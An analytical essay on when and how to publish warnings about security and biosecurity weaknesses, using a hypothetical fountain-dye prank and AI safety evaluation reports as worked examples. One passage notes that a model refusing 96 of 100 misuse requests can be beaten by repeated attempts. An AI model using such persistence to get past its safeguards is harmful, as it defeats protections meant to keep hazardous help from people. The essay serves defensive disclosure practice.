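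This advice is better suited to protecting a place than to warning about a kind of attack. A stadium can take its floor plan off its website and still sell tickets, but an official who warns about a kind of attack has to say something about it. ProtectUK, the police website that now carries the advice, also says that a venue may divert attackers' attention elsewhere. This substitution helps the venue more than the country. CPNI cites over five years of research and testing, but gives no figures on how many attackers changed their plans.

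### Six questions, in order

Before publishing a warning, its writer can ask:

1. Is the claim true?
2. Which audience would learn something new?
3. Does it add an idea, a higher perceived chance of success or a more attractive payoff?
4. Can the audience act on it?
5. Would a private warning do?
6. Can the writer truthfully describe the barriers, and the risk of getting caught, beside it?

A warning must first be true, because a false alarm can encourage attackers without helping anyone. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when scientists reported a new type of a well-known toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. When other laboratories obtained samples, they found that the antitoxins did work. Until then, the frightening conclusion was public, but few scientists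 had what they needed to correct it. A writer who has to withhold the evidence should therefore get somebody independent to check it before announcing the conclusion.

The answer to the second question depends on which attackers the writer has in mind. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they probably know it already. If the likely attackers are many and unsophisticated, most of them may never discover even something easy on their own.

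The third question is best asked phrase by phrase, because one sentence can do all three kinds of harm. Even condemning a weapon can make it look attractive. According to Lewis and colleagues, the public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty, led Japan to believe that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and inspired it to develop its own.

Writers who know about attention hazards can still create them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that its finding is an attention hazard and argues that concealing it would hold back safeguards. That defence is reasonable, but the same passage says that AI models can enable people with limited training "to perform at or above expert levels", without repeating that the tasks took place on a computer. The paper could have acknowledged the hazard without restating the finding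 in a more alarming form.

The security expert Stephen Flynn argued for telling the public more. In testimony, he recalled that ordinary passengers stopped the only hijacked aircraft that failed to reach its target on 11 September 2001. FAS's *A Different View of Homeland Security Information*, which summarises his testimony, is sympathetic but asks exactly when disclosing a weakness promotes security. The answer depends partly on whether the audience can act. People can report a suspicious purchase or demand a repair, but being told how many would die gives them nothing to do.

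If the answer to the fifth question is that only a few people can act, that favors staged disclosure, which means telling those people before the public. In 2005 ABC News investigated security at research reactors on 25 university campuses. According to Boyd, it told the universities and the government about its findings six weeks before the broadcast, which gave them time to tighten security. A fixed deadline doesn't suit every weakness, however. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) notes that America's cybersecurity agency may publish a software flaw after 45 days even if nobody has repaired it. A gap in DNA screening might take longer to close, or might be impossible to close.

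Owners who are warned privately can also leave the weakness unfixed. Shapiro and Siegel cite a congressional analysis which found that companies protected from liability tell the government more about their weaknesses but are less likely to fix them. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted similar protection for those who disclose AI risks. It would be safer to make such protection conditional on fixing the problem.

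A warning meant to discourage attackers needs discouraging facts that are true. A failure rate is usually safer to publish than an account of where attempts went wrong, which could help the next attacker. Captured documents can also supply such facts. Shapiro and Siegel favour releasing information about terrorists' internal problems whenever society can use it better than the terrorists can, which they think is generally true.

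Someone other than the writer should check the answers. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes reviews before, during and after each of RAND's own biosecurity research projects. Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the scores place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. The scores are still guesses, but an independent reviewer has less reason than the researchers to underestimate the risk.

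### One warning in three forms

Suppose pranksters have found a dye that turns public fountains purple but is hard to make. In tests, trained chemists got a lasting colour in 3 of 20 attempts on ordinary fountains and in none of 20 on fountains with a new filter. The city has 40 fountains. 28 have the filter, and filters for the other 12 would cost £60,000. Pranksters dyed two fountains last year, and the police identified the culprits both times.

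An official who wants the money might begin with the left-hand column.

| Official's first draft | Revision | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone could turn our fountains purple." | "Some of our fountains need new filters." | What the filters are for |
| "We have no way to stop it." | "Most already have them, and the rest would cost £60,000." | A sense of urgency |
| "It is only a matter of time before they all go." | "Police identified the culprits in both cases of tampering last year." | Nothing, since the forecast had no basis |

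"Anyone" is false, and it raises the perceived chance of success. The second and third sentences make the result sound spectacular. In the revision, the official still asks for the money but doesn't name the prank, so voters can't judge whether £60,000 is a fair price for preventing it. If the council has to debate the request in public, the official could add that the filters "stop people colouring the water", which reveals the idea but doesn't make the prank sound easy.

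The chemists' abstract has a different audience, because engineers need to know whether the filter works.

| First draft of the abstract | Revision | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| "We show that a cheap dye can turn a fountain purple." | "We tested a filter that removes dye from fountains." | The main reason for the research |
| "The colour lasted for up to nine hours." | "Trained chemists produced a lasting colour in 3 of 20 attempts without the filter and none of 20 with it." | The worst case, which moves to the body of the paper |
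| "Cities are dangerously unprepared." | "We have told the owners which fountains lack the filter." | The means to check that list |

The second revision is honest, but its figure of 3 in 20 could still encourage a prankster who expected to succeed 1 time in 100, even though it would disappoint one who expected to succeed half the time. The chemists should still publish the figure if engineers need it to decide whether the filter is worth buying. They should not write that the filter "prevents" dyeing, because even if all 20 attempts fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 14 percent.

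Suppose an AI company has tested whether its model helps beginners make the dye. The model scored 80 percent on written questions, and chemists scored 60 percent. In a practical test, 3 of 30 beginners with the model succeeded, compared with 2 of 30 with only the internet.

| First draft of the safety summary | Revision | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| "The model outperforms expert chemists." | "The model beat chemists on written questions, which do not measure practical skill." | A simple comparison |
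| "It could enable beginners to dye fountains." | "Beginners did about as well without it, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect." | A yes or no answer |
| "Our safeguards prevent misuse." | "The model refused 96 of 100 test requests, and we review accounts that keep trying." | Complete reassurance, which was false |

The review of accounts matters because someone who keeps trying can get past a 96 percent refusal rate. If each request has an independent 4 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 56 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

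*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The criteria are meant to preserve the evidence while leaving out the hazardous parts. Under them, a company should say what kind of attacker it has in mind, which scores would show that the model has or lacks a worrying ability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. It can omit sensitive details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then attests to them in the report.

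*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, sorts the information by audience. The public gets the main findings and the study's limitations, trusted experts get fully specified accounts of a possible attack, and only people who need to act on a particular model's weaknesses learn of them. As under California's law, the public part still includes the overall level of risk, which can itself attract attention. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also restrict reassuring conclusions. Authors could mention evidence from the most restricted tier as background but could not use it to call a model "below threshold".

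In all three forms, the qualification belongs in the same sentence as the claim. Some reports on the AI executives' June 2026 letter left out a qualification that came one sentence after the claim.

### Voluntary restraint and the right to know

Boyd wants scientists, journalists and ordinary citizens to practise this kind of discipline without a law requiring it. Public disapproval would enforce it, and the government would provide a discreet channel for reporting weaknesses. Before a journalist publishes a weakness, Boyd would ask whether anyone can fix it in time and whether there is another way to alert the government. He points out that American physicists held back results on nuclear fission during the Second World War, and that after a cult poisoned 751 people in Oregon in 1984, a medical journal agreed not to describe the method for twelve years.

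Boyd's own article shows how difficult restraint is. To illustrate irresponsible publishing, he repeats several of the methods he objects to seeing in print, some in detail. He also acknowledges in a note that he co-wrote an analysis proposing new terrorist plots.

Laura Donohue argued the opposite during the milk dispute, in CISAC's *Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*. She accepted that secrecy had made sense for nuclear weapons, because the science was complex, had few other uses and could remain an American monopoly for a while. But she argued that biology is too widely known, and too useful to medicine, to be kept secret. She also thought officials would overuse the power to suppress research. Under a 1951 law, the government had imposed secrecy on work as mundane as voice scramblers for citizens' band radio. She warned that companies may lobby against expensive protections, so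 citizens need to know when they are missing.

Boyd and Donohue both discuss an Australian experiment from 2001, in which a modified mouse virus killed even vaccinated mice. Because the virus is related to smallpox, people feared that somebody could modify a human virus in the same way. Donohue says publication led scientists around the world to work on the problem, and in 2003 an American university announced an effective defence against a similar but deadlier virus. Boyd reports that one of the Australian researchers came to think the work "should never have started in the first place". Donohue and the researcher could both be right, because even scientists who should not have produced a dangerous result may do best to publish it. That is why Lewis and colleagues want researchers to consider the hazard before they begin.

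The real conflict between Boyd and Donohue is over weaknesses that are slow or expensive to fix. Boyd thinks publicising such weaknesses achieves little. Donohue's argument implies that they need publicity most, since nobody may pay for repairs until the public demands them. The history of the power grid supports her, because a compulsory security rule came only after national attention. But Donohue says citizens should know when their services "lack security precautions", and they can demand repairs without knowing more than that. The scientists who worked on the virus needed much more detail, so her case for open research is harder to reconcile with Boyd's view.

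In 2003 the editors of leading life-science journals sided with Boyd, agreeing that they should modify or refuse a paper if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit. They have seldom done so. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, editors have almost always published papers on making viruses more dangerous in full, often with an editorial explaining their value.

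If an editor cuts details from a paper, somebody has to store them and control who sees them. An American advisory board wanted details removed from two bird flu papers, but reversed its position in 2012 after coming to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that a board member, Ken Berns, also said there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and that no agency would take on the job. Editors who want authors to withhold data therefore need an arrangement like the one that now controls access to the data on DNA screening.

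### When suppression advertises the secret

In 1979 the government sued the *Progressive* to suppress Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. According to Boyd, the case inspired another author to print similar information as an act of civil disobedience. The government stopped trying to silence Morland only after that, and both articles came out.

The Department of Energy's usual "no comment" would have been safer, but only because the department gave that reply routinely. If an agency refuses to comment only on accurate articles, it confirms them by refusing, so it has to give the same reply to inaccurate ones.

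In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of a former intelligence officer's memoir, and a censored edition became a bestseller. Dozens of uncensored advance copies were already in circulation, so readers could compare the two versions and see which passages officials considered secret.

Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts to keep a hazard secret often publicise it and show attackers which approaches experts fear most. The Oregon embargo was a quiet request to a single journal. But it is hard to say how often suppression backfires, because the public rarely hears about the attempts that succeed.

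AI companies could give away secrets by varying what they leave out of their reports. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to name the broad field of biology they tested, but says they may want to conceal the specific branch depending on the results. If a company names the branch in every report except one, readers will suspect that it found something dangerous there. It could avoid this by deciding what to omit before it sees the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) suggests that researchers openly record that a restriction exists and why, and release the material once the risk falls. These records would also reveal less if researchers kept them routinely.

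### Why false reassurance is a poor remedy

CPNI says that any promotion of security "must be truthful", which rules out exaggerating the defences to avoid encouraging attackers. It warns that an attacker who discovers a deceit may stop believing anything else the organisation says, and may even feel motivated to continue. If the city claimed that all 40 fountains had filters, a prankster could disprove it by looking at one of the 12 without them. He would then find the true statement about the police less convincing too.

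Defenders would also hear the claim, and councillors who believed that every fountain had a filter would see no reason to spend £60,000 on new ones. If the lie halved attempts on the 12 unprotected fountains from ten a year to five, but meant that the filters were installed after three years instead of one, those fountains would face 15 attempts before installation instead of 10.

The NPSA's aim of convincing attackers that they will "almost certainly fail" is therefore safe only where that is close to the truth. A venue with weak defences can keep quiet about the weaknesses while it fixes them. It can also mention the defences it does have in vague terms, since an attacker who investigates will find that they exist.

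An honest reassurance can become false as technology improves, so it should state what was tested, when, and with what result. "AI cannot help beginners in the laboratory" may already be wrong, but a dated report of a particular trial's result will still be true when better models arrive.
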